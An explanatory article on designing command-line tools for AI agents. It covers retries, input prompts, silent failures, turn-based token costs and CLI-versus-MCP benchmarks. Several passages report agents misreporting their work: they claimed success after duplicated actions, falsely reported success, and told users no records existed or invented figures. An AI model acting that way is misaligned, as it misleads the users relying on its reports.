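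Automatic retries by the scaffolding reduced the share of runs with the right number of actions from 72% to 50%. Agents also failed to notice duplicated actions, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one. Woo and colleagues tested their retry advice only on read-only and benchmark tools, and they warn against giving it for actions that are unsafe to repeat.

A command can help by reporting any uncertainty about what happened. After a timeout, `hothouse` could print "the watering may have started; run 'hothouse log' to check" instead of just "failed".

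### When a command waits for an answer

A program that prompts for a password or a "yes" can hang an agent, just as the prompt for a conversation ID hung Kiro. Whether it does depends on how the scaffolding connects the program's input. The program waits if the scaffolding leaves a terminal open and nobody types. If the scaffolding closes the input, the program detects that no answer is coming and either fails or uses a default.

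Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, ran 158 commands that they had chosen because they ask for input. Not every command could run in both settings:

| Outcome | Terminal open, nobody typing | Input closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits until stopped | 123 | 14 |
| Fails with an error | 0 | 81 |
| Returns 0 without doing the action | 0 | 18 |
| Acts without the confirmation | 0 | 12 |
| Finishes normally | 2 | 31 |
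| Total | 125 | 156 |

Closing a command's input prevents most hangs but can cause silent failures. With closed input, `docker system prune` removes nothing and still reports success, and `ssh-keygen` creates a key with an empty passphrase. Seven of the eight scaffoldings that Yang and colleagues examined close the input when no terminal is attached.

Hanging at an open terminal while waiting for an answer also multiplied token use by 2.9 on 15 tasks. Scaffolding that types into a permanently open terminal can answer a command's question by accident. In one run, an agent had already queued a `cd` command, which changes the directory. A database script read that text as the answer to its question and rebuilt the database.

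In public records of agent runs, Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls that waited for input. A quarter of them came from a single program asking permission to download another. Their remedy is software that detects a waiting program and shows the agent the question. Across 225 runs with five models, false reports of success fell from 34 when input was closed to nine with this software. More simply, a command's developer can make it exit with an error that names the missing flag when no person is present.

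### Failures without a message

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a silent failure from a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results with the value `vp`, but none with `vice_president`. When the company size range was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the filter without reporting an error and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no range.

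The researchers then made small changes to valid requests, such as using a synonym or a different separator, and sent them to services from 27 companies. Some services still interpreted the altered value correctly. Among the rest, 44 of 61 altered requests failed silently when only a sentence in the description stated the rule about permitted values, compared with none of 111 when the schema stated it in a form that software could check.

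That contrast is partly a result of the setup. All requests passed through Monid, a gateway that checks them against the schema and can enforce only the rules the schema contains. Monid produced 110 of the 111 errors. The 44 silent failures are more informative, because they show that the companies' own servers often didn't reject bad values that the gateway let through. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, and they tested a limited selection of cheap, read-only services.

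Agents handled failures badly when they got an empty result instead of an error message. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent had tried another value in only 11, and none of those attempts worked. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Models got one parameter wrong in all 88 attempts when its description gave a single example of a permitted value, but right in all 89 when the schema listed the permitted values.

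These results support rejecting unknown flags, fields and values instead of ignoring them. If `hothouse` ignored flags it didn't recognize, a typo such as `--flw low` would water the tomatoes at medium flow and return zero. An error takes the agent one turn to correct, and the message can list what the program accepts. Monid's rejections included such a list, while all 14 rejections from the companies themselves contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". In a separate check, Li and colleagues found that four of five services ignored a parameter that their schema did not declare.

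Strictness also has drawbacks. A script written for a newer version of a program will stop on an older one that lacks a flag, even if the flag hardly mattered. A strict program may also reject harmless variations, such as capital letters, and it needs a complete list of permitted values. The documentation of one car search listed only "used" and "new", although the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. A check based on that documentation would have rejected a valid request. A reasonable compromise is to accept variations with only one possible meaning, print how the program interpreted them, and reject everything else.

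Strict checking can't catch a permitted value that means something other than what the agent intended, just as it can't catch a number in the wrong unit. Xu and colleagues note that the highest priority is 1 in some interfaces to the task manager Todoist and 4 in others.

### When a hint makes things worse

A hint can do harm if the agent can't follow it. Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. 949 of the messages included a next step, and half of those steps depended on information about the caller that the server couldn't access, such as whether the caller had a terminal.

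Xu and Wu tested two such hints on agents that could only call tools. When a login had expired, agents recovered in 82% of runs if the error message stated only the cause. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command lowered this to 45%, although the agents had a login tool that would have solved the problem. The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested, fell from 75% to 6%. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally.

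The other hint, for a rate limit, was "Wait before retrying." Agents recovered in only 6% of runs with that hint, and in 88% when the hint also named the call to repeat. An agent with a shell can run a terminal command and can wait, so both hints would probably do it less harm. But it may still be unable to open a web page or change an account's settings.

A hint can also encourage an agent to force an action through. Suppose the agent repeats its watering command after a timeout and gets this reply:

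```
error: bed B4 was watered 2 minutes ago
use --force to water it again
```

The first line tells the agent what it needs to know, that the original command worked. The second line suggests `--force`, which would water the tomatoes a second time. None of these experiments tested a hint that names an override, but an agent that follows instructions literally might well use it. A safer second line would be "run 'hothouse log' to see past activity", with `--force` explained only on the help page.

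## What does it cost to build up a task over many turns?

The scaffolding resends the whole conversation at every turn, so most of the text an agent pays for is text it has sent before. Even with prompt caching, a job done in twelve short turns can cost more than twice as much as the same job done in four longer ones. An agent can save turns by giving the shell more to do in each one, but then it sees less of what happens between steps.

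### The formula

Suppose the first request contains F tokens: the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each turn then adds d tokens, made up of the command the model writes and the output that comes back. The first turn sends F tokens, the second sends F + d, the third F + 2d, and turn number T sends F + (T − 1)d. The total input is the sum of these:

T·F + d·T(T − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because the first command's output goes to the model T − 1 times, the second command's output T − 2 times, and so on.

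With F = 5,000 fixed tokens per turn and d = 800 tokens added by each turn, an agent that takes twelve turns to finish a job sends 60,000 + 52,800 = 112,800 tokens. If it combines its commands and finishes in four turns that each add 1,000 tokens, it sends 20,000 + 6,000 = 26,000, less than a quarter as many. If it takes 24 turns that each add 800 tokens, it sends 340,800, about three times as many as for twelve.

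### What caching changes

With caching, only 13,800 of the twelve-turn job's tokens are billed at full price, made up of the first 5,000 and eleven additions of 800. The other 99,000 come from the cache at a tenth of the price, so they cost as much as 9,900 full-price tokens. The whole job costs the equivalent of 23,700 full-price tokens, compared with 9,800 for the four-turn job.

Some models now have a larger discount. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for most models, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. The table gives the cost of both jobs in full-price tokens:

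| Price of cached text | 12 turns | 4 turns | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full price (no caching) | 112,800 | 26,000 | 4.3 |
| A tenth | 23,700 | 9,800 | 2.4 |
| A twentieth | 18,750 | 8,900 | 2.1 |
| A fortieth | 16,275 | 8,450 | 1.9 |

A larger discount makes the number of turns matter less, but the long job still costs nearly twice as much as the short one when cached text is charged at a fortieth of the normal input price. These figures leave out the charges for storing text in the cache and for output. Anthropic adds 25% to the price of text that it stores for five minutes, which raises the second row to 27,150 and 11,800. Output costs five times as much as input, so if the model writes 200 tokens a turn in the long job and 400 in the short one, output adds the equivalent of 12,000 input tokens to the long job and 8,000 to the short one.

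A single cache miss can undo much of the saving. If the agent waits too long before its twelfth turn and the cache expires, it pays full price for all 13,800 tokens in that request. This adds 11,700 to the 23,700, an increase of about half. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a request with more than 100,000 tokens also costs five times as much per token, and cached tokens count toward that limit. With the numbers above, a conversation would exceed the limit at turn 120.

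Alier Forment and colleagues give a real example from their own work. They built their study of agent costs with Claude Code over eight days, in two sessions with 3,610 turns between them:

| Type of token | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Input read from the cache | 1,612,245,965 |
| Input written to the cache | 48,680,662 |
| Other input | 6,805 |
| Output | 3,798,219 |

The average turn sent about 460,000 tokens and produced about 1,050, a ratio of 437 to 1. The cache supplied 97.1% of the input. The work ran on a subscription, so there was no bill per token. Anthropic usually charges a tenth of the base input price for cached reads, 1.25 times for cache writes and five times for output. At those prices, cached reads would make up about 67% of the cost, new input 25% and output 8%. If cached reads were priced at a fortieth instead, their share would fall to about a third and new input would become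 the largest item.

### Turns matter more than the size of the output

In ordinary coding runs, cost depends much more on the number of turns than on how much each command prints. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analyzed 600 published runs by two models in two scaffoldings and calculated what each run would have cost with near-perfect caching. Depending on the model and scaffolding, the typical command returned only 118 to 286 tokens, while the typical run took 60 to 134 turns. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), and average output size for 4%. The tenth of runs with the most turns cost about seven times as much as the tenth with the fewest, although their outputs were smaller.

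Cost rose with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. Longer runs would tend to cost more anyway, since a run's cost is the total for all its turns. But an exponent above 1 means the average turn also costs more in longer runs, which is the effect of resending. The runs came from models with downloadable weights, and the collection excluded runs that hit their turn limit.

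Kumar and Pandey did not test whether an agent could skip some of those turns and still succeed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint that it sometimes could. They ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often, but they were not noticeably more successful than in the moderately priced runs. Some of that repetition may have been necessary, because an agent that has made a mistake has to look again.

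### When is a help page cheaper than a catalogue?

A tool catalogue of C tokens is part of every request, so over T turns it adds C·T tokens. If the agent reads a help page of h tokens at turn k, the page is included only from the next turn on, so it adds h·(T − k) tokens. The agent also needs an extra turn to read the page, and that turn resends everything else.

Suppose a job needs a given number of working turns, and the agent first spends two extra turns reading two help pages of 400 tokens each. F is again 5,000. The table shows the catalogue size, in tokens, that would cost the same as reading the two help pages. Any smaller catalogue is cheaper than reading help. In the last two columns, cached text is priced at a tenth of the normal rate.

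| Working turns | No caching | Caching, new catalogue | Caching, catalogue already stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6,000 | 1,750 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 1,840 | 1,350 | 2,560 |
| 30 | 1,150 | 1,070 | 1,390 |

Published estimates for large catalogues work out to 600 to 700 tokens per tool. At that rate, 6,000 tokens is about nine tools and 1,150 is fewer than two. So a catalogue is cheaper for short jobs with a few tools, especially when an earlier job has just cached it. Help pages are cheaper for long jobs, or when the agent needs only a few of many operations. As the job gets longer, the extra reading turns matter less and the break-even point approaches 800 tokens, the length of the two help pages.

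The greenhouse job from earlier had only two working turns, so it would probably have used fewer tokens with a catalogue. Twelve schemas of about 100 tokens each would take 1,200 tokens.

The timing of a lookup also affects the total. Without caching, reading one 400-token page before the first of ten working turns adds 9,000 tokens, while reading it after the eighth adds 12,200. The later lookup resends the page fewer times, but its extra turn also resends a much longer conversation. Waiting uses fewer tokens only if the page is longer than what an ordinary turn adds.

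A shell also takes few tokens to describe. Anthropic counts 325 tokens for its bash tool's definition and about 6,600 for its browser tools, although the second figure includes a general prompt of a few hundred tokens. An agent can also retrieve descriptions from a tool catalogue as it needs them. One scaffolding that Alier Forment and colleagues tested sends two gateway tools instead of the server's 44 descriptions, which it retrieves on request. The comparison above therefore applies only to catalogues that a scaffolding sends in full.

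In *Agent-first CLIs are about reducing turns, not JSON*, the pseudonymous developer Keyboards Down suggests a compromise for command-line programs. After watching Claude use turn after turn to read nested help pages, the developer added a `--capabilities` option to an email program. It prints a single list of every command and marks which ones accept several messages at once, which offer a dry run and which are destructive. An agent can then go directly to the right help page. The list is short for a program with five mail commands, but for one with 700 it would be a lot to read.

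### Time and mistakes

Every turn also takes time. In the programmer Kun Chen's benchmark of browser tools, the average times work out to between four and six seconds per turn. At five seconds each, twelve turns take a minute and four take 20 seconds. The real difference would be smaller, since the longer commands needed to use fewer turns take longer to write.

More turns also give the agent more chances to misread a result or copy a value incorrectly. If each turn goes right 98% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it finishes a twelve-turn job correctly 78% of the time and a four-turn job 92% of the time. This calculation overstates the advantage of fewer turns, because agents correct many of their mistakes and because a command that combines three operations can still fail at any of the three. Combining operations removes only the mistakes that happen between them.

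Mistakes also increase token use, because an agent that has gone wrong takes more turns and resends its failed attempts with each one. In the study by Alier Forment and colleagues, the median failed run used about twice as many input tokens as the median completed one.

### Combining commands

An agent can save turns with pipes and scripts. Suppose the user asks it to water the tomatoes now. With `hothouse`, the agent could look up the bed and water it in a single turn:

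```
hothouse beds | grep tomatoes | cut -d' ' -f1 |
while read bed; do hothouse water "$bed" --minutes 15; done
```

The first line lists the beds, keeps the ones with tomatoes and cuts each line down to the bed code. The second line waters every bed on that list. This works if B4 is the only bed with tomatoes. But if the original listing also contains `D2  tomatoes (seedlings, keep dry)`, the loop waters D2 too, before the agent has seen the warning.

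The exit code can also be misleading. If the login has expired, `hothouse beds` fails and prints an error, but the loop receives no input, so the whole command returns zero. If watering B4 fails and watering D2 succeeds, the command also returns zero, because the shell reports the result of the last command in the loop. Bash's `pipefail` option would catch the expired login but not the failed watering. To catch a failed watering, the script has to check each result inside the loop and stop at the first failure.

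If a script stops halfway, the agent may correct it and run all of it again, so any bed already watered gets water twice. A long script is therefore safest when its commands are idempotent or when it records which steps it has finished. Models may also be worse at repairing a program than at repairing a single call, as Mak and colleagues suspected.

A sensible compromise is to run the steps that only read in one turn, look at the results, and then run the steps that change something in the next. The agent could list the beds and print the help for `water` in one turn, then water B4 in the next. This takes one more turn than the loop, but the agent sees the note about the seedlings before it waters anything.

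Batch commands raise the same question. Keyboards Down's email program can pass the IDs of all unread messages older than 30 days directly to its archive command. This may replace dozens of calls, but the agent doesn't see the senders or subjects of the messages it archives. That risk may be acceptable for archiving, which is easy to undo, but would be less acceptable for deleting or sending.

### Python instead of bash

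The largest controlled test of how such choices affect turns is by Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. They gave agents 65 real software bugs to fix and varied how the agents could act on the code. There were six setups:

- Bash only, the baseline.
- Bash plus small structured tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files.
- Bash plus a search tool that accepts questions in plain language.
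- Bash plus a tool for recording hypotheses.
- Bash plus a scratchpad for notes.
- Python only, where the agent writes blocks of code instead of calling tools.

Three models, Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted every bug ten times in every setup, for a total of 11,700 runs. The setups were meant to differ in form, not in what the agent could do. The researchers inspected 100 of the Python blocks and found that 97 did something the bash agents could also do.

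The models fixed about as many bugs in each setup, but they took far fewer steps with Python. A step is one action and its result, so it corresponds to a turn.

| Model | Steps, bash only | Steps, Python only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 77 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 |

In the paper, Python took up to 41.6% fewer steps and up to 56.3% fewer tokens than bash. Neither figure compares Python with a catalogue of structured calls. The largest reduction in steps comes from Qwen, since the other two models saved only about 30%. The paper does not name the model with the largest reduction in tokens. It is more likely to be Qwen than Kimi, because Qwen's average input fell by about 800,000 tokens and Kimi's by 300,000, but there is no corresponding figure for Sonnet.

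Qwen and Kimi wrote and got back from commands about the same total amount of text with Python as with bash. Python saved tokens because this text accumulated over fewer turns, as the formula predicts. Sonnet also wrote a third less with Python. With bash, it often rewrote a whole file several times before testing it, whereas with Python it tended to edit and test in the same step. In a smaller follow-up on other coding tasks, which tested only Qwen and Kimi, Python again reduced the number of steps for both models but did not always save tokens. On debugging tasks, Qwen took about seven fewer steps but used 200,000 more input tokens.

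The small structured tools had a different benefit. They made the agents more consistent, which the researchers measured as the chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed:

| Model | Bash only | Bash and small tools | Python only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

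The paper's largest improvement here is 4.7-fold, from Qwen's rise from 2.0% to 9.4%. Both percentages are small, and the improvement shrank to about threefold with 30 attempts per bug instead of ten. The stronger models gained little, probably because the small tools prevent clumsy mistakes that those models seldom make. With bash alone, Qwen made 3.1 errors per run in its commands and edits, compared with 0.4 for Kimi and 0.5 for Sonnet. The small tools nearly eliminated Qwen's malformed commands and cut its broken edits from 1.6 per run to 0.2.

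The small tools also cut Qwen's input by 32%, but raised Kimi's and Sonnet's by 20%. These stronger models had been combining more operations in each bash command, and the small tools split that work into separate turns. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with four other models. Ready-made file and search tools helped the models that were weak at bash, while the capable ones worked about as well with bash alone, at a substantially lower cost.

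Newer models may gain less from switching to Python. The models in Xu, Saghir and colleagues' study averaged only 1.15 to 1.5 operations per bash command. The newer models that Mak and colleagues tested put a median of four commands in each call. The two studies counted differently and used different tasks, but current models already seem to do in bash much of the grouping of operations that Python encouraged in older ones.

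### Printing less

A command can also save tokens by returning less text, for example by printing three or four fields per record instead of all of them, or by cutting off long text. This reduces d in the formula, but the saving is usually modest. Kumar and Pandey calculated that shortening nearly every output of 200 tokens or more would save 11% to 19%. Shortening only very large outputs would save close to nothing, because such outputs are rare and often come so late that shortening them affects few later turns. About half of all output tokens came from editing tools, which print the changed part of the file back to the agent, and the agent probably needs to see most of that.

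Cutting text is risky if the agent doesn't notice that anything is missing. In Kumar and Pandey's runs, the scaffolding cut off 518 outputs. In 468 cases it added advice, such as searching for a narrower pattern, and the agent's next action was a narrower request 76.9% of the time. In the other 50 cases it only marked the cut, and the agent narrowed its request 44.0% of the time. The advice wasn't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a narrower request doesn't guarantee that the agent found what it was missing. Still, a note with the full length and a way to get the rest takes only a few tokens.

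Removing old output later adds a cost, because it changes the beginning of the prompt. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to compress an agent's context, therefore counts everything after a cleared message as new input. Suppose the scaffolding in the twelve-turn job removes 2,000 tokens of early output just before turn nine. This saves the equivalent of 200 full-price tokens on every later turn, but the text after the removed output is billed once at full price. That costs about 3,000 tokens more than leaving the conversation alone, so the job would have to continue for about 15 turns to break even.

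The main reason to remove old output is to keep a long job within the context window. Fan and colleagues found that removing it mattered most with small windows, where runs would otherwise have ended early. They also stored the removed text so that agents could ask for it again, but agents rarely did, and the option did not improve their success.

### AXI: a program designed around turns

Chen has combined many of these ideas in AXI, a set of ten design principles for command-line programs that agents use. Several shorten the output by using a compact format instead of JSON, showing few fields by default, and truncating text unless the agent passes `--full`. Others are meant to save turns, for example by including the total count in a list and ending each result with suggestions for the next command. The rest include printing an explicit "0 results" message, rejecting unknown flags, and providing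 concise help for every subcommand.

Chen tested a browser program built on these principles against six alternatives. There were 14 tasks, such as finding a fact on Wikipedia, with five runs of each task per program, or 490 runs in total. The figures are averages per task:

| Interface | Success | Cost | Time | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AXI program | 100% | $0.074 | 21.5 s | 4.5 |
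| Small browser scripts | 99% | $0.078 | 28.6 s | 4.9 |
| Ordinary browser CLI | 99% | $0.088 | 24.6 s | 4.8 |
| MCP server converted to a CLI | 100% | $0.091 | 29.7 s | 7.6 |
| MCP, tools found by searching | 99% | $0.096 | 29.4 s | 7.5 |
| MCP, all tools in the prompt | 99% | $0.100 | 26.0 s | 6.2 |
| TypeScript code that calls the MCP tools | 100% | $0.120 | 36.2 s | 6.4 |

Only one of the 70 runs failed, a success rate of 99%, so the programs differ meaningfully only in cost and time. The number of turns explains only part of the difference. Converting the MCP server to a CLI made it slightly cheaper even though the agent took more turns, presumably because the prompt no longer contained about 30 tool descriptions. In the formula, the drop in F more than offset the increase in T.

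Some of AXI's commands do several things at once. One fills in a search box, submits it and returns the new page. Another opens a page and prints its tables, which let the agent find recent Nobel laureates in two turns for about $0.05. The agent that wrote TypeScript took 4 to 11 turns and spent $0.10 to $0.19. But a combined command saves turns only if it fits the task and the agent knows it exists. In two of the transcripts Chen published, the agent first tried `navigate`, a command AXI doesn't have, and then had to read the help, so it used two of its four calls to find the right command. On a task that involved several websites, the best run with small browser scripts was cheaper than AXI because it batched the visits.

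Chen wrote the principles and the AXI programs and also ran the benchmark, so Chen has an interest in the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the agent and the judge. A designer who knows the tasks can also give a program commands that suit them, even unintentionally. The benchmark compares complete programs, so it can't show which of the ten principles helped.

In a second benchmark, with 425 runs on GitHub tasks, an AXI program that wraps `gh` succeeded every time, at $0.050 per task. The ordinary `gh` succeeded in 86% of runs, at $0.054 per task, so the main difference was in success rate rather than cost. An example on Chen's page suggests why. When a project has 126 labels, `gh label list` prints the first 30 and no total, while the AXI version prints the count first. An agent using `gh` could easily answer 30 when asked how many labels there are.

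## Does a command line beat a structured tool catalogue?

A command line does not consistently beat a structured tool catalogue. In published comparisons, agents using MCP have needed between about a third and 32 times as many tokens as agents using a command line. Much of that spread seems to come from factors other than the protocol, such as which scaffolding runs the model and how much of the catalogue the scaffolding sends to it. The strongest arguments for MCP concern passwords and permissions, which these comparisons did not measure.

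### The benchmarks behind the debate

The best-known figures come from Scalekit's *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (2026). The company had Claude Sonnet 4 answer five questions about a public GitHub repository, such as which language the code is in. One agent had a shell with `gh`, a second had the same shell plus about 800 tokens of tips on using `gh`, and a third had GitHub's MCP server with 43 tools. Each agent attempted each question five times, for 75 runs in all.

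The MCP agent used 4 to 32 times as many tokens as the agent with the plain shell. The gap was widest on the easiest question, where the MCP agent used 44,026 tokens, nearly all of them from the catalogue, and the shell agent used 1,365. The tips cut the number of calls by a third but raised token use on four of the five questions.

Scalekit also reports that MCP failed in 28% of runs and the command line in none. All seven failures were timeouts while connecting to GitHub's server, so the failure rate reflects that server's availability during the test, not how well a model uses a catalogue. The projected monthly bills, $3.20 for the command line and $55.20 for MCP, don't follow from the token counts. At the price Scalekit quotes, 10,000 runs of even the cheapest question would cost about $41 with the command line.

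Scalekit's business is authentication for MCP servers. In *Token cost of giving agents too much*, its chief technology officer, Madabhushi, says more than 100 servers in production use it. Scalekit is also building a gateway that would send agents fewer tools, and the benchmark helps make the case for it, though a result that makes MCP's token use look high may seem to go against the company's interest. Madabhushi acknowledges that the test covered only a developer automating their own work.

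Sources also cite a figure of 35 times, but they disagree about where it came from. Alier Forment and colleagues trace it to MindStudio, which sells a platform for building agents, and note that MindStudio attributed it to large catalogues and many calls. StackOne's *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* credits it to Jannik Reinhard's test on Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Some of the apparent agreement between sources may be repetition. OnlyCLI's *Stop paying the MCP token tax*, which promotes a program that generates CLIs, lists a benchmark by the firm Vensas as independent confirmation, but the range it gives, 4 to 32 times, is the same as Scalekit's.

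### Results that favor MCP

Kelly, in *CLI vs. MCP vs. Code Mode*, reports a test in which the command line used the most tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 12 tasks on the payment service Stripe in three ways: with the `stripe` command, with Stripe's MCP tools called one at a time, and in "code mode", where the model writes a short program that calls the MCP tools. Every task succeeded in all three. Nearly 70% of the command line's tokens went on a single task, creating an invoice, which took it 19 steps. MCP took 12 steps and code mode took four. Subtracting that task reverses the order of the first two:

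| Tokens | Command line | MCP | Code mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 tasks | 711,555 | 506,970 | 294,924 |
| Creating an invoice | 497,556 | 168,480 | 38,847 |
| The other 11 tasks | 213,999 | 338,490 | 256,077 |

So the headline result depends on one task, and Kelly reports no repeated runs. The result still fits the cost formula, because the command line took the most steps on that task. But the command-line agent had only one tool, which passed a string of arguments to `stripe`. Without a full shell, it apparently couldn't write loops or scripts, which code mode allowed. Kelly works on code mode at Port of Context, which contributed it to the open-source agent goose, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Port of Context Eliminated Production Agent Failures*.

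A larger test also favored MCP. *MCP vs CLI Is the Wrong Fight* (Mao and Pradhan, 2026) offered agents operations from GitHub, the task tracker Linear and Singapore's bus information service, both as MCP tools and as commands in a program called `benchctl`. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 91.7% of runs with the MCP tools and 83.3% with the program. Successful runs with the program used 2.9 times as many tokens, because the agent usually had to list the operations and read a description before making the call.

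Mao and Pradhan work at Smithery, whose business is MCP. They generated `benchctl` automatically, and no model had seen it before, so it lacked the advantage of familiarity that a program like `gh` has. That advantage can be large. With only `curl` and no documentation, agents succeeded in 91.7% of runs on GitHub, 41.7% on the bus service and 16.7% on Linear. On GitHub, agents did as well from memory as they did on average with MCP tools.

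The same study contains one of the few tests of what a list of commands should include. Agents succeeded in 45.8% of runs when given 826 GitHub operations in a flat list. Sorting the operations into a hierarchy made no difference, but adding descriptions and alternative names to the hierarchy raised the success rate to 79.2%. In a separate experiment, adding a search command raised the success rate from 75% to 87.5% and cut the median number of actions from ten to six.

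The layout of results can matter too. Ranger's *The Hidden Cost of Fewer Tokens* compares a CLI and an MCP server that offer the same commands. The agent needed many more calls with the CLI because the CLI returned values differently.

### Seven scaffoldings and one task

Alier Forment and colleagues designed their study to explain why such figures disagree. They gave every agent the same job in a private GitHub repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a directory contains. Afterwards, they queried the repository to check the branch, the patched file, the pull request and the file count, instead of accepting the agent's own claim of success.

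They ran the job in seven scaffoldings with five models, though not in every combination. In the command-line runs, the agent had a shell and `gh`. In the MCP runs, it had GitHub's server with 44 tools, and the researchers removed the shell's GitHub login so that the agent couldn't switch to `gh`. Two small open-source scaffoldings, pi and Tau, don't support MCP, so they ran only with the command line. The table gives the median number of input tokens in completed runs:

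| Scaffolding | Command line | MCP | MCP ÷ command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pi | 14,660 | – | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | – | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 | 16.09 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 | 0.84 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 | 0.95 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 | 0.57 |

In the first column, which shows the study's main result, Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as pi, even though none of these runs had an MCP server attached. The models differ somewhat between rows, but the range was still 24-fold with GLM-5.2, which ran in all seven agents, from 13,588 tokens in pi to 322,868 in qwen-code. Claude Code sends descriptions of 27 built-in tools, and its first request contains about 22,000 tokens before the task adds anything, which is more than pi used for the whole job.

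Caching narrows the cost gap. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, then at the study's cache rates Claude Code's input cost roughly 16 times as much as pi's, instead of 28 times.

The comparison of interfaces was inconclusive. In 13 cases, the same scaffolding and model completed the job with both MCP and the command line. In those cases, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The highest ratio came from the smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B, running in Codex. It made 108 tool calls with MCP and 16 with the command line.

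Most of the other ratios could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated identical runs, the longest typically used 1.5 times as many tokens as the shortest, and in one case 5.4 times as many. They conclude that a single comparison can't detect a difference of less than about twofold. Nine of the 13 ratios fall between 0.61 and 1.30.

Each interface failed in three of 19 runs, and in the repeated runs each succeeded in 25 of 29. The failed MCP runs cost more, at 12.9% of MCP spending against 2.2% for the command line, but six failures are too few to generalize from. Without the smallest model, the command line failed once in 14 runs and MCP three times, though the researchers chose that split after seeing the results. One combination, qwen-code with GLM-5.2 and MCP, failed all four times they tried it.

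A mistake during the study shows how easily such a test can mislead. The researchers gave one MCP server the name of a credential instead of the credential itself, so GitHub refused every call. The agent still called tools, completed part of the job and used an ordinary number of tokens. Only its closing message revealed the fault. Counting that one run as a failure of MCP would have raised the share of money wasted from 12.9% to more than 40%.

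The study used only one task, on a service with both a mature CLI and an official MCP server. Most configurations with commercial models ran only once. pi and Tau differ from the other scaffoldings in many ways besides lacking MCP, so their low cost can't be attributed to its absence. The result favors small, purpose-built agents, which the researchers had argued for in an earlier paper. Some numbers in the text don't match the tables. For example, the MCP runs' overall token use is twice the command line's in the text, but about 1.6 times in the table (187,954 against 119,916).

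### The same actions in two notations

Comparisons like these usually change what the agent can do as well as how it asks for it. In the study by Bechard and colleagues, for instance, missing operations explained about half of the catalogue agents' deficit. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, removed this difference. They offered identical actions in two notations and sent both through the same software. Moving to a desk looks like this as a structured call:

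```json
{"name": "alfworld__go", "arguments": {"destination": "desk 1"}}
```

As a command, it looks like this:

```
bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'
```

Six models attempted 334 tasks in each notation. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, WebShop is a simulated online store, and ScienceWorld sets simple science experiments. Each cell gives the score out of 100 with commands, then with structured calls:

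| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8, 41.8 | 58.3, 64.1 | 41.0, 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8, 35.1 | 59.5, 56.8 | 46.9, 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7, 20.1 | 59.5, 64.4 | 39.5, 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9, 78.4 | 61.6, 65.7 | 61.3, 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3, 95.5 | 83.0, 83.5 | 77.5, 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7, 67.2 | 84.5, 83.3 | 51.2, 54.0 |

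Commands did better in ten of the 18 pairs and structured calls in eight. By far the largest gap was 36.6 points, for Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, but the next larger model in the same family did slightly better with structured calls. Without the 36.6-point gap, the average difference is half a point. Many of the remaining gaps are only a few points, which could easily be chance with 100 to 134 tasks per cell.

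Formatting mistakes don't explain the large gap. On ALFWorld, 22.6% of Qwen3-14B's attempted actions failed with either notation. But it needed 57 model calls per task with structured calls and 47 with commands, so with structured calls it was probably choosing valid actions that didn't help. The pattern reversed on WebShop, where the same model needed 14.2 model calls with commands and 9.6 with structured calls. The notation evidently affects which action a model picks as well as whether it writes the action correctly.

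Shi and colleagues compared each pair of runs step by step and found that 94.3% of pairs diverged, usually early and usually because the model chose a different action. They don't report how often two runs in the same notation diverge, which would help interpret this figure.

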